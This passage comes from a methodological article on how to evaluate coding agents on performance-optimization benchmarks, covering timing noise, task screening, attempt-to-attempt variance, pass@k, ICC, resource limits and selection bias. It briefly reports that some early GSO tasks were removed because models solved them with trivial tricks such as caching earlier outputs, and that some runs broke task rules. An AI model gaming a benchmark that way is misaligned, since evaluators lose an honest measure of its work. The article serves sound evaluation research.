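| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
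| Ran in all 12 replays | 98 | 138 | 498 |
| Reference patch faster than the original code in all 12 | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| Met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 | 39 | 11 | 411 |
| Median change in running time | −54.20% | −0.03% | −56.04% |
| Median variation between replays, in percentage points | 3.81 | 1.41 | 2.41 |
| Variation ÷ size of change | 0.07 | 43.23 | 0.04 |

The variation is the standard deviation of a task's twelve results, and the table gives the median over tasks. SWE-Perf had the lowest variation, so it did badly because its gains are tiny, not because its timing is unusually noisy. On 101 of the 138 tasks that ran, the median change was within five percentage points of zero. Even a tenth of the current noise would be more than four times the median gain. If SWE-Perf's gains were as large as GSO's typical gain, its existing noise would hardly matter.

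The comparison puts SWE-Perf at a slight disadvantage. Chen and colleagues calculated its change from the benchmark's own minimum gain, which deliberately understates improvements, but used the measured speedup for the other two benchmarks. The count of patches that were faster in all twelve replays is more encouraging. If the replays were independent, a patch with no effect would be faster in all twelve about once in 4,096 tries. Most of the 48 therefore probably speed up their tests, though usually by too little to meet the 5% rule reliably.

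When a task's speedup is not larger than the noise, the most likely cause is the choice of workload. SWE-Perf's unit tests, written to check correctness, take 0.28 seconds on average and may spend very little of it in the code that the developer improved. In an experiment with SWE-fficiency, Ma and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to write workloads for the same expert patches that human annotators had written workloads for. The patch gave no significant speedup on 47% of the model's workloads, and the human workloads showed the larger improvement in 76% of cases. The model saw only the code, while the annotators could also read the developers' discussions, and a newer model would probably do better. A task that fails a screen may therefore contain a good optimization and need only a better workload.

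An overall benchmark score can be steady even when the timings of some tasks are not. Ma and colleagues timed three agents' SWE-fficiency patches three times on one type of machine, and each agent's overall score varied by less than 1%. They conclude that differences in rank reflect "genuine capability gaps and not measurement noise". Their test supports the claim about measurement noise, at least on that type of machine. But it retimed the same patches, so it doesn't show how much the scores would change if the agents wrote new ones. On other machines, 28 of the 498 reference patches were slower than the original code at least once.

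### Why twelve checks in a row are too strict

GSO and SWE-fficiency have almost the same median gain, but 38% of GSO's tasks met their benchmark's rule in every replay, compared with 83% of SWE-fficiency's. Much of this gap probably comes from the difference in rules. SWE-fficiency times one workload per task, while GSO requires every selected test to reach its threshold. A GSO task with ten tests has to pass 120 checks over twelve replays. If each check has a 99% chance of success and they are independent, the task passes all of them about 30% of the time.

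Even with a single test, requiring every replay to pass removes sound tasks whose speedup is close to the threshold. Suppose a patch has a true speedup of 1.25 and each measurement has a typical error of 3%. A measurement falls below the threshold of 1.2 about 9% of the time. The chance of passing twelve in a row is then only about one in three, so the rule will usually reject the task. At a true speedup of 1.5, the same noise would almost never cause a failure.

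Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may undercount usable tasks. They wanted a set they could trust for later analysis, and for that purpose losing good tasks is better than keeping bad ones. The rule kept 39 of GSO's 102 tasks, but some of the other 63 may still be useful. The reference patch beat the original code every time on 52 of those 63, and GSO combines a task's tests into one score, so a single test with a speedup of 1.15 doesn't necessarily make that score unreliable.

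Requiring ten passes out of twelve would keep the task in the example 92% of the time. Averaging the twelve measurements is better still, because the average has an error of only 0.9% and would almost never fall below 1.2. The evaluator should also look at the average for each type of machine, since a patch that helps on Intel and does nothing on AMD could have a respectable overall average. (These calculations treat the replays as independent. Rounds on the same machine share its peculiarities, so the real benefit of averaging is smaller.)

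### A screening procedure

The following procedure uses only the original code and the reference patch:

1. Choose the types of machine that the claim will cover.
2. On each, run several rounds in random order with three programs: the original, a second copy of the original as a null test, and the original with the reference patch. Use new processes and, for compiled code, new builds.
3. In each round, calculate the log speedup of the reference patch. Let G be the average over all rounds and V the standard deviation between rounds.
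4. Keep the task if the average speedup exceeds a minimum on every type of machine and G ÷ V exceeds a second cut-off.
5. Try to repair tasks that fail, then screen them again with fresh measurements.
6. Publish the final list before running any agent.

The ratio G ÷ V indicates how much timing the task will need later. Suppose one agent achieves the whole gain and another achieves half of it, so that their log speedups differ by G ÷ 2. After n rounds the standard error of that difference is about V × √(2 ÷ n). For the difference to be twice its standard error,

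n = 32 ÷ (G ÷ V)²

A task needs one round if its ratio of gain to variation is 6, and four rounds if the ratio is 3. At the ratio of SWE-Perf's median gain to its median variation, it would need about 60,000 rounds.

Here are four invented tasks, with a minimum speedup of 1.1 and a minimum ratio of 3.

| Reference speedup | Variation between rounds | G ÷ V | Rounds needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
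| 2.00 | 4% | 17 | 1 | Keep |
| 1.25 | 15% | 1.5 | 15 | Repair |
| 1.06 | 1% | 5.8 | 1 | Drop or enlarge workload |
| 1.02 | 3% | 0.7 | 74 | Drop |

The ratio isn't enough by itself. The measured speedup of 1.06 is steady, but a gain this small could come partly from a fixed feature of the setup that every round shares. The exact minimum speedup is a matter of judgment. *PerfAgent* uses GSO's threshold of 1.2 because a smaller speedup might be due to timing variance alone.

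The task with 15% variation is worth repairing. A larger input or a quieter machine may help. For SWE-fficiency, Ma and colleagues give each timing job four dedicated virtual processors and memory attached to the same part of the machine, and they keep the container software's background work on separate processors. They also build every container in advance so that installation never overlaps with timing.

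Step 5 needs fresh measurements because tasks whose measured speedup was too high by chance are more likely to pass a cut-off. Rescreening every failed task until it passes would also let some in by luck, so each task should be rescreened only once after a repair.

Evaluators have to set the cut-offs before they see the agents' results, for the same reason that they have to set the scoring rule first. Using agents' results to choose tasks can bias the ranking even if the evaluators have no favorite. Shetty and colleagues tried early GSO candidates on a few models and removed tasks that the models could solve with trivial tricks, such as storing earlier outputs. This is sensible quality control, but removing the tasks that one model solves easily puts that model at a disadvantage in the ranking. It is safest to screen tasks with models that won't be ranked.

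### What screening leaves out

A screened benchmark supports only the narrower claim that one agent is better at finding large speedups. Many valuable speedups are small. Ma and colleagues cite software changes in Google's data centers that had an effect of about 10% and were worth an estimated millions of dollars, and a change of that size would fail GSO's usual threshold. An agent that reliably finds 5% improvements might be very useful to a company with thousands of servers and still get no credit on the benchmark.

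Screening can also change how agents compare with human experts. Ma and colleagues found that models often matched the expert where the expert's speedup was small but fell far behind where it was large. Removing tasks with small expert speedups would therefore make agents look worse relative to experts. That comparison may be more meaningful, since matching a tiny improvement takes little skill, but readers should know which tasks it includes.

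A task may also allow a larger speedup than its reference patch achieves. On one GSO task, the human developer added a simple check to some code that reads image files. The model o4-mini rewrote the code to read only the essential metadata instead of unpacking every frame, which Shetty and colleagues call "a fundamentally superior approach". If the human's gain had been 3%, a screen would have discarded the task, even though agents could differ enormously on it. Evaluators can keep such tasks and report them separately, as long as they decide to do so beforehand.

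Dropping sound tasks also reduces precision. If the claim is about optimization in general, going from 102 tasks to 39 similar ones makes the standard error 1.6 times as large. The gain in precision from the opening example applies only when the discarded tasks have no speedup to find.

### Tasks that every agent solves

A large speedup is necessary for telling agents apart, but it isn't sufficient. If every agent matches the expert on a task, they all get the same pass/fail score.

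Chen and colleagues looked for this problem in the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks that had survived all their replays. Among ten public submissions available by the end of April 2026, every task had at least one correct patch, 449 had one that beat the original code, and 384 had one that matched or beat the reference patch. On most of the other 66 tasks, the best patch came close to the reference. It reached a median of 85.3% of the reference speedup on the 9 GSO tasks and 87.9% on the 57 SWE-fficiency tasks, including 27 where it reached at least 90%.

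The figure of 384 overstates how saturated the benchmarks are, because it includes every task that at least one of ten submissions solved. No single submission came near that total. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, beat the expert on 258 of SWE-fficiency's 498 tasks. A task that one agent solves and nine don't is still useful for ranking them. But the result suggests that the reference patches will soon be too easy as targets.

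Only tasks on which exactly one agent succeeds help show which of two agents is better. *PerfAgent* compares its own agent, which receives a summary of where the program spends its time, with the OpenHands scaffold, both using GPT-5.1. On GSO's 102 tasks, both agents matched the expert on 13 and neither did on 55. Of the other 34, the new agent alone matched the expert on 27 and OpenHands alone on 7. On a 100-task version of SWE-fficiency, exactly one agent succeeded on 56 tasks, the new agent on 52 and OpenHands on 4.

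Removing the 68 uninformative tasks, on which the two agents tied, after seeing the results exaggerates the difference between them. On all 102 tasks, the agents score 39.2% and 19.6%, a gap of about 20 points. On the 34 decisive tasks alone, they score 79% and 21%, a gap of 59 points, although neither agent has solved any more tasks. The reported score should therefore include the ties. Tasks that neither agent solves also become useful as agents improve, while tasks that all agents solve rarely become useful again unless the target changes.

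When agents all beat the expert on a task, scoring the size of the speedup can still separate them, because one may have made the program three times as fast and another five times. Another option is to set a harder target, which Chen and colleagues expect future benchmarks to need. The fastest public patch could serve as that target, but if one of the competing agents wrote it, that agent has already met the target. Its old patch shouldn't count as a success, and every agent should make new attempts.

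## Measuring how much one agent varies from attempt to attempt

Even if a task has a large and steady speedup to find, the same agent may find it in one attempt and miss it in the next. Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026), in *HPCAgent-Bench*, asked an agent based on the model Qwen3.8-27B to speed up a text-search program 20 times, each time from a fresh start. The worst result ran at half the speed of the baseline program, and the best ran almost 100 times as fast. The attempts had settled on different algorithms:

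| Method in the submitted program | Attempts | Median speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook search algorithm | 5 | 0.90 |
| Automaton without branches | 3 | 4.17 |
| Looking up several symbols at once | 4 | 10.6 |
| The same, with parallel threads | 4 | 79.4 |
| Packed bits and vector instructions | 3 | 11.1 |
| The same, with parallel threads | 1 | 97.8 |

Anyone who ran this agent once had a one-in-four chance of getting the textbook algorithm and concluding that the agent couldn't speed up the program.

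### Why identical attempts diverge

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every possible next token, and the server turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 1, the server uses the model's own probabilities. Lower values favor the most likely tokens, and at 0 the server always takes the token with the highest score.

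Attempts can differ even at temperature 0, partly because computers round the result of each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different token scores depending on how busy the server is. These differences rarely change which token the model picks unless two tokens are almost tied for the highest score. Bjarnason and colleagues list batching, parallel processing, rounding and hardware-specific optimizations among the causes of variation at temperature 0.

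An attempt contains thousands of tokens, so near-ties between possible next tokens are bound to come up. For one of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the median pair of attempts first differed at token 5 with a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0 delayed the first difference to token 56 but did not prevent it.

Attempts that differ by only a few words early on can end differently, as did the two bug-fixing attempts described near the start, which split after 93 tokens at temperature 0. The web framework Django has a Paginator class that divides long lists into pages, and the task was to change it so that a program could loop over the pages directly. One attempt continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first searched a single file, and later inserted the new method in the wrong place and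 broke the file's syntax. The second searched the whole directory, looked at the code more carefully and found the right place.

Tool errors and timeouts add more variation, because the agent reads a different message and then acts differently. An optimizing agent also times its own edits, so a noisy timing can determine which idea it pursues. And a hosted model may change between attempts. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) fixed the agent versions and model names in their experiments but point out that the software, load and routing behind a hosted model can change at any time.

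### 60,000 attempts at fixing bugs

The largest published experiment on this variation is by Bjarnason and colleagues. They tested three open models on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from real projects. The models were Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with further training for coding) and the larger Devstral 2. Each model worked in two scaffolds, the minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, 0 and the one its developers recommend. The researchers ran each of these twelve configurations on the full benchmark ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets, in percentage points.

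| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 (0.7) | 16.4 (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 (1.4) | 22.3 (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 (1.0) | 20.4 (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 (1.5) | 19.2 (1.5) |
| Devstral 2, nano-agent | 63.5 (1.1) | 63.8 (1.6) |
| Devstral 2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 (1.5) | 35.4 (1.7) |

Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. That is about what the standard deviations predict, since the range of ten normally distributed values averages 3.1 standard deviations. (It would be wider with more runs, so the standard deviation is the better figure to compare between studies.)

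Temperature 0 didn't reduce the spread for any of the six combinations. It seems to have increased the spread for four of them, but a standard deviation estimated from ten runs has an error of roughly a quarter, so these increases are weak evidence. Temperature 0 had a much clearer effect on DeepSWE-preview's average score, which fell by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other. Evaluators who set the temperature to 0 to get steadier results may therefore not get them, and may be measuring a worse agent than the one people use.

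Temperature 0 was an unreliable remedy in other experiments too. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, includes pairs of runs at temperature 0 whose first attempts had identical settings. Between two such runs, the result switched between pass and fail on 11.5% of 980 tasks with one model and 12.7% of 820 tasks with another. Budanaz and colleagues found that, on the text-search program, temperature 0 cut the standard deviation of the log speedup from 1.73 to 0.57 for Qwen3.8-27B but raised it from 0.67 to 1.38 for another model, OSS-120B.

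Bjarnason and colleagues studied bug fixing, not optimization, and the models they tested are older and much weaker than today's best. Their figures show that the problem is real, but researchers have to measure the spread again for other agents and tasks.

### Solving a task once and solving it every time

An average of 34.4% could mean that an agent always solves the same third of the tasks, or that it has a one-in-three chance on each. Repeated attempts can tell these apart. If an agent made n attempts at a task and solved it c times, pass@1 is c ÷ n, and the formula given earlier for kernels turns the same counts into pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The chance that all k succeed, written pass^k and usually read "pass hat k", is in the same notation

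pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

If an agent succeeds in 4 of 10 attempts at a task, its pass@1 is 40%, its pass@2 is 67% and its pass^2 is 13%. The benchmark score for each metric is the average over all tasks.

For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, at the recommended temperature, Bjarnason and colleagues report a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. So with five attempts at each task, the agent fails all five on about 47% of tasks, succeeds in all five on about 16%, and has mixed results on the remaining 37%. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. The tasks therefore differ a lot in difficulty for this agent, but its results on many of them also vary from attempt to attempt.

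A stronger agent can be more consistent. Devstral 2 in nano-agent had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, so it solved 27% of the tasks in some of its five attempts but not all. Consistency matters most to someone who regularly lets an agent submit changes unattended.

### The spread of a pass/fail score

The mixture of steady and unsteady tasks determines how much a benchmark score varies. Suppose an agent solves task i with probability p_i. Its result on that task is 1 with probability p_i and 0 otherwise, and the variance of such a result is

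(1 − p_i)² × p_i + p_i² × (1 − p_i) = p_i(1 − p_i)

If the attempts at different tasks succeed or fail independently, the variances add up. The score is the number of successes divided by the number of tasks, N, and dividing a quantity by N divides its variance by N². The variance of a single-run score is therefore

(p_1(1 − p_1) + p_2(1 − p_2) + … + p_N(1 − p_N)) ÷ N²

Let v be the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks. Then the standard deviation of the score is √(v ÷ N). If the standard deviation is 1.5 points on 500 tasks, v is 0.015² × 500 = 0.1125. A benchmark of 102 tasks with a similar mix of difficulties would have about the same v, so its standard deviation would be √(0.1125 ÷ 102), which is the 3.3 points mentioned earlier.

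Each task contributes most when the agent solves it half the time, and nothing when the agent always or never solves it. Here are three invented agents that all average about 40% on 102 tasks:

| Chance of solving each task | Standard deviation of a single run |
|---|---|
| 40% on every task | 4.9 points |
| 100% on 30 tasks, 50% on 22, 0% on 50 | 2.3 points |
| 100% on 41 tasks, 0% on 61 | 0 |

Calculating the run-to-run spread from the average score alone is therefore a mistake, because it treats every task as equally difficult. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small model made four attempts at each of 128 tasks in one session and four more in another. It never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10, so only 35 had mixed results. The standard deviation of a session's score was 1.01 points when calculated from the variation within tasks, but 1.75 points when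 calculated from the overall success rate of 19.5%.

As agents improve, more tasks become "always solved" and scores vary less from run to run. But a weak agent's scores can also be steady. In *SWE-NFI* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve code without changing what it does, GPT-4.1 in a minimal scaffold had an overall improvement of 0.0 in all five runs.

Evaluators can estimate v from very few attempts per task. With k attempts and c successes, an unbiased estimate of p(1 − p) for one task is

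c(k − c) ÷ (k(k − 1))

A single task's estimate is very rough, but the average over a hundred tasks is useful. With two attempts per task, that average is half the share of tasks whose result changed. *WatchPoint*'s 11.5% therefore implies a v of 0.058, which would give a standard deviation of 2.4 points on 102 tasks. Similarly, the standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to about 112 tasks changing between two runs. The two runs' scores typically differ by only 2.1 points because most of the gains and losses cancel.

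This method is much more precise than calculating the standard deviation of the benchmark scores directly. Three runs give only three scores, and a 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation based on three values extends from about half to six times the estimate. Three attempts at each of 102 tasks contain far more information. However, the method assumes that results on different tasks are independent. If the model server was slow throughout one run, many tasks may have failed together, and the scores will vary more than v suggests. When there are enough runs, comparing the two estimates is a good check on this assumption.

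### Repeated attempts at optimization tasks

The same reasoning applies to speedups, with the variance of the log speedup in place of p(1 − p). If the log speedup on each of N tasks has a standard deviation of σ between attempts, the average over those tasks has a standard deviation of σ ÷ √N.

Budanaz and colleagues measured σ with 20 attempts at each of four programs, at a temperature of 1. Combined over the four, σ was 1.09 for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.41 for OSS-120B. On a benchmark of 40 such programs, a single run's geometric mean speedup would typically be off by about 19% for the first model and 7% for the second. Four programs are too few to represent a benchmark, and σ varied widely among them. With Qwen3.8-27B, it was 1.73 for the text-search program and 0.08 for a machine-learning program. Budanaz and colleagues think σ was small for the machine-learning program because the baseline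 already ran in parallel, which left the agents to tune the program rather than restructure it. On a third program, OSS-120B got a speedup of 0.99 in all 20 attempts, which is another case of an agent being consistent without making the program faster.

Part of the difference between two attempts is measurement error, and evaluators can estimate that part by timing the same patches again. In *KernelShift* (2026), timing a kernel again on a new machine changed its speedup by a median of about 1%. Across three fresh runs of an agent based on GPT-5.6-luna, the result for each kernel varied by a median of 9.7%, and the overall score for 32 kernels varied by 4.5%. Nearly all the variation came from differences in the code the agent wrote.

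Measurement error can matter more in other benchmarks. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 32 scientific programs to speed up and scored them on the average share of running time saved, so a correct program that is twice as fast earns 50%. Over three independent runs, the standard deviation of the score was 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Hy4-Preview. Judging the same submitted programs again moved the scores by about 1.5 points. For GPT-6 Astra, this suggests that judging accounts for a third of the variance and the agent's search for the rest, but the split is very uncertain with only three runs.

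Timings for most of the frozen programs varied by only about 3%. But ten of the 173 programs were judged correct on some runs and incorrect on others, partly because the judge draws new test inputs for many tasks and some programs' numerical errors were close to the limit. If a program that saves half the running time fails one such check, the score falls by 1.6 points.

Four agents in the main ranking, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Hy4-Preview and Hy4, scored between 45.0% and 49.2% in a single run each. The variation that Liu and colleagues measured is large enough that these four could easily finish in a different order next time. The researchers warn against ranking agents that are a few points apart.

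Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, found similar variation on 65 tasks in which agents had to repair web applications that the researchers had deliberately slowed down. The score is the percentage of lost speed the agent recovers. Nine combinations of model and scaffold made three runs each, and the standard deviation ranged from 1.0 to 5.9 points. Depending on the combination, 23% to 51% of tasks scored zero in one run and above zero in another.

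Large differences between agents can still be visible despite this amount of luck. An earlier version of Accelerate Bench ran eight agents three times, and the same agents came first, second and last every time, while only the other five changed places. *GPUPhysBench* (2026) tests agents on physics simulations on GPUs. Over three runs, Claude Opus reached at least half the reference speed on 64% to 66% of tasks and GPT on 38% to 42%, so one run of each would have been enough to rank them.

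Agents are much harder to compare on a single task, because luck doesn't average out across tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that learns to predict flight delays, and scored its predictions on data the agents never saw. The score, AUC, is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. After they excluded runs that broke the task's rules, the highest and lowest average scores among the pairings differed by 0.0095, less than the standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs of a typical pairing. When they compared two agents on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time, depending on the pair. Rerunning a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002, so the agents' choices caused almost all of the variation between runs.

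### Intraclass correlation

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting an agent's consistency as an intraclass correlation, or ICC, a statistic that medical researchers use to check whether repeated measurements of the same patients agree. It is the share of the variance in individual results that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = variance between tasks ÷ (variance between tasks + variance within tasks)

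If the agent either always or never solves each task, the ICC is 1. If every task has the same chance of success, it is 0. For pass/fail results, the variance within tasks is v, and the two variances add up to m(1 − m), where m is the average score. This links the ICC to the spread of a single run:

standard deviation of the score = √((1 − ICC) × m(1 − m) ÷ N)

For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, a standard deviation of 1.5 points and an average of 34.4% imply an ICC of about 0.5.

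Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test that requires web searches and reasoning. On the 26 hardest questions, GPT-4o averaged 6.6% with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.30, and GPT-5 averaged 44.2% with an ICC of 0.63. They conclude that GPT-5 was both more capable and more consistent. They also gave both models web search and tested them on 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts. GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o (77% against 64%) but had a lower ICC (0.50 against 0.74). They argue that an improvement in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC improves too.

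That rule is too strict, because the ICC depends on the mix of tasks as well as the agent. Suppose agent A always solves one half of the tasks and never the other half, while agent B has a 99% chance of solving each task. A's ICC is 1 and B's is 0, even though B is the better agent. The GAIA figures show a milder version of the same problem. The published variances give a v of 0.044 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions and 0.094 for GPT-5. GPT-5's score would therefore vary more from run to run, by 6.0 points compared with 4.1 for GPT-4o, although its ICC was twice as high. Its ICC was higher because it solved some of the questions reliably, while GPT-4o failed nearly all of them.

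Estimating the ICC also seemed to require many attempts. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the estimate fell from 0.43 with two attempts per question to 0.34 with eight and 0.30 with 64, and Mustahsan and colleagues suggest using 32 or more for such tasks. Much of this drop comes from their formula, which uses the variance of the tasks' averages as the variance between tasks. With few attempts, luck makes those averages differ more than the true success rates do. To correct for this, one can subtract the variance within tasks divided by the number of attempts from the variance of the averages, as described earlier for process averages. The estimate is then 0.28 with eight attempts and 0.30 with 64.

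Mustahsan and colleagues developed the method for pass/fail results, used a language model to grade the answers, and tested mostly models from 2025 on questions unrelated to optimization. For speedups, the ICC would depend heavily on the tasks. A benchmark where one program allows a hundredfold gain and another only 20% has a very large variance between tasks, so even an erratic agent could have a high ICC. For comparing two agents, v or σ is more useful, because the error in their scores can be calculated directly from it.

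### Memory limits, time limits and interrupted attempts

Agents work in containers with limited memory and processor time, and these limits affect their scores. In its 2026 post *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, Anthropic reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks in a command-line terminal, differed by 6 percentage points between the tightest and loosest limits. This difference is larger than the gap between many neighboring agents on a leaderboard.

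Anthropic at first treated each task's recommended resources as both the amount guaranteed to the container and the limit at which the system would kill it, so a brief jump in memory use could end an attempt that was going well. According to a summary by the software company ZenML, Anthropic compared six settings and found that extra resources, up to about three times the recommended amount, mainly prevented these accidental failures. Beyond that, they in effect made the benchmark easier by helping agents solve tasks they couldn't otherwise have solved, for example with approaches that needed a lot of memory.

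Anthropic therefore recommends setting the guaranteed resources and the kill limit separately, with a gap large enough to absorb brief peaks but too small to change scores by more than the noise. This matters at least as much for optimization benchmarks, because agents may compile large libraries and run heavy workloads many times in one attempt.

Time limits can penalize an agent for a slow model server. Budanaz and colleagues limited the number of tokens per attempt instead and did not compare running times, because their server needed up to 32 hours to produce the same number of tokens with one model, Kimi-K2.7. Another option is to set a time limit so generous that it rarely matters. After calibration runs with plenty of spare resources, Terminal-Bench 4.0 gave every task eight hours. The strongest models rarely or never ran out of time, but Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. It used 21.6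 billion tokens on the benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The same limit can affect two agents very differently, and repeating the attempts under that limit won't remove the difference.

Faults in the tasks and their software also shift scores, though often for all agents together. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Some defects appear after release, when outside software that a task depends on changes. Repairing the tasks raised scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking of 19 agents. Comparing one agent's score from before the repairs with another's from after them would be badly misleading, so Terminal-Bench now requires new runs whenever the tasks or their resources change.

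The model's provider can also interrupt an attempt. In Accelerate Bench, automatic safety filters stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on three of the 32 tasks because they misclassified the work as cybersecurity or biology. Liu and colleagues counted these as failures, which gave the agent a score of 59.4% and reflects what a customer would have experienced in that setup. Its score on the other 29 tasks was 65.6%, which reflects how the agent performs when nothing interferes.

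When a lost connection or machine crash interrupts a run, Liu and colleagues replace it with a new run specified in advance and use the new result, whatever it is. If evaluators could reject that result, they could keep restarting an agent until it had a good run.

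## Comparing agents that try many times and keep the best

In the text-search experiment, 20 attempts by one agent gave speedups from 0.5 to almost 100. Reporting the best attempt makes the agent look far better than reporting a typical one, which had a speedup of roughly 10. Many systems are built to make many attempts and keep the best. In an evolutionary search, for example, software keeps a collection of programs, uses a language model to modify one of the better ones, scores the new version and adds it to the collection, often hundreds of times.

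Keeping the best of k attempts raises a score in two ways. First, the best attempt really is better than a typical one, and anyone who can run k attempts can get that improvement. Second, the measurements used to pick the best attempt contain errors, and the highest measurement probably includes a lucky error, so it overstates how good the selected attempt is.

### The false gain from picking the highest score

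Suppose an agent writes 100 equally fast versions of a program, and each measured speedup has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3%. The best measurement stays below a given value only if all 100 do. For this to happen half the time, each measurement must have a 0.5^(1/100), or 99.3%, chance of staying below that value, which puts the value 2.46 standard deviations above the mean. The average of the best measurement is slightly higher, at 2.51 standard deviations, so the winner looks about 7.5% faster than the other versions even though it isn't.

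| Equally fast candidates | Average lead of the highest measurement, in standard deviations | With 3% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6% |
| 40 | 2.16 | 6.5% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 9.7% |

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, described this problem for business decisions. A manager who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The chosen option's estimate is then 0.85 on average. In a 2007 correction to some of the paper's figures, Smith and Winkler confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart.

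Attempts at optimization usually do differ in true speed. Let s be the standard deviation of their true log speedups, e the standard deviation of the timing error, and κ the number from the middle column of the table. If both are roughly normal, the highest measurement exceeds the average of all candidates by about

κ × √(s² + e²)

The share of this lead that is real is s² ÷ (s² + e²), and the rest is selection bias. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives a more general version of this formula for AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves.

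With ten complete attempts, s = 0.2 and e = 0.03, the winner appears to lead by 0.311, of which 0.304 is real. Timing error hardly matters here because the attempts found quite different solutions. If an agent instead tries 100 small variations of one program, with s = 0.02 and the same timing error, the winner appears to lead by 0.090, but only 0.028 of that is real.

Agents also select within an attempt when they time an edit and keep it if the program seems faster. Suppose an edit makes the program 3% slower and the timing error is 3%. The edit looks like an improvement 16% of the time, and when it does, the average measured gain is 1.6%. An agent that tried only edits like this one would record repeated gains while its program got slower.

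Hu and Tang measured the effect in a related setting, where language models rewrote their own instructions for answering questions and kept a rewrite if it scored better. When the models chose between rewrites using 16 questions, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on unseen questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

### Measuring the winner again

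The simplest remedy is to ignore the timings used to select the winner and time it again, together with the original program, in fresh sessions and new builds. Errors in the new timings did not influence the choice, so they are as likely to lower the result as to raise it. Hu and Tang found that using 64 fresh questions removed the average bias from the reported gains, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points, so fresh measurements still need enough repetitions.

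New timings are also unbiased only until evaluators use them to choose a winner. If evaluators re-time five finalists with an error of 1% and pick the fastest, the new timing makes the winner look faster than it is, by up to 1.2% on average. The winner then needs a third set of timings.

In *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares Using Language Models*, Pirazzini and Lange (2026) used an evolutionary search to find faster programs for least squares, the standard method of fitting a linear relationship to data. During the search, several candidates ran on the same machine at once, which made the timings noisy. When they re-timed the winners of separate searches side by side on new problems, the ranking differed more than once from the one during the search.

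Carefully re-timing every candidate would take a lot of compute. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) recommends a cascade, in which a quick test screens all candidates and only the best ones get a thorough test. The paper estimates that re-testing the top 20% takes half as much compute as testing every candidate thoroughly.

Gideoni and colleagues developed this advice after searching for scaffolds that help a small model answer competition mathematics questions. The search methods had scored each scaffold on 30 questions, three times each. When the researchers repeated the test ten times, the chosen scaffolds scored lower than they had during the search. There was also no clear difference between the scaffold from ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary search system, and the one from simple random sampling. ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance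 of outscoring the other in a single run.

If nobody can run the winner again, evaluators can still correct its score. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which here means multiplying the winner's lead by the share that is real. For the 100 small variations, this reduces the lead from 0.090 to 0.028. In Hu and Tang's data, a similar correction cut the average overstatement with 16 questions from 5.0 points to 0.6. The correction depends on good estimates of s and e, so a new measurement is safer.

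The winner also needs a test on unseen inputs, because the search may have picked a program that suits only the inputs it was scored on. One of Pirazzini and Lange's programs saved time by sampling rows of the data. It always reached the required accuracy on problems whose rows were about equally important, like those in the search, but failed all 60 runs on problems where a few rows mattered most. Pirazzini and Lange then ran a new search that included two such problems among its ten, and the resulting program passed 50 of the 60 runs.

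### The real gain from more attempts

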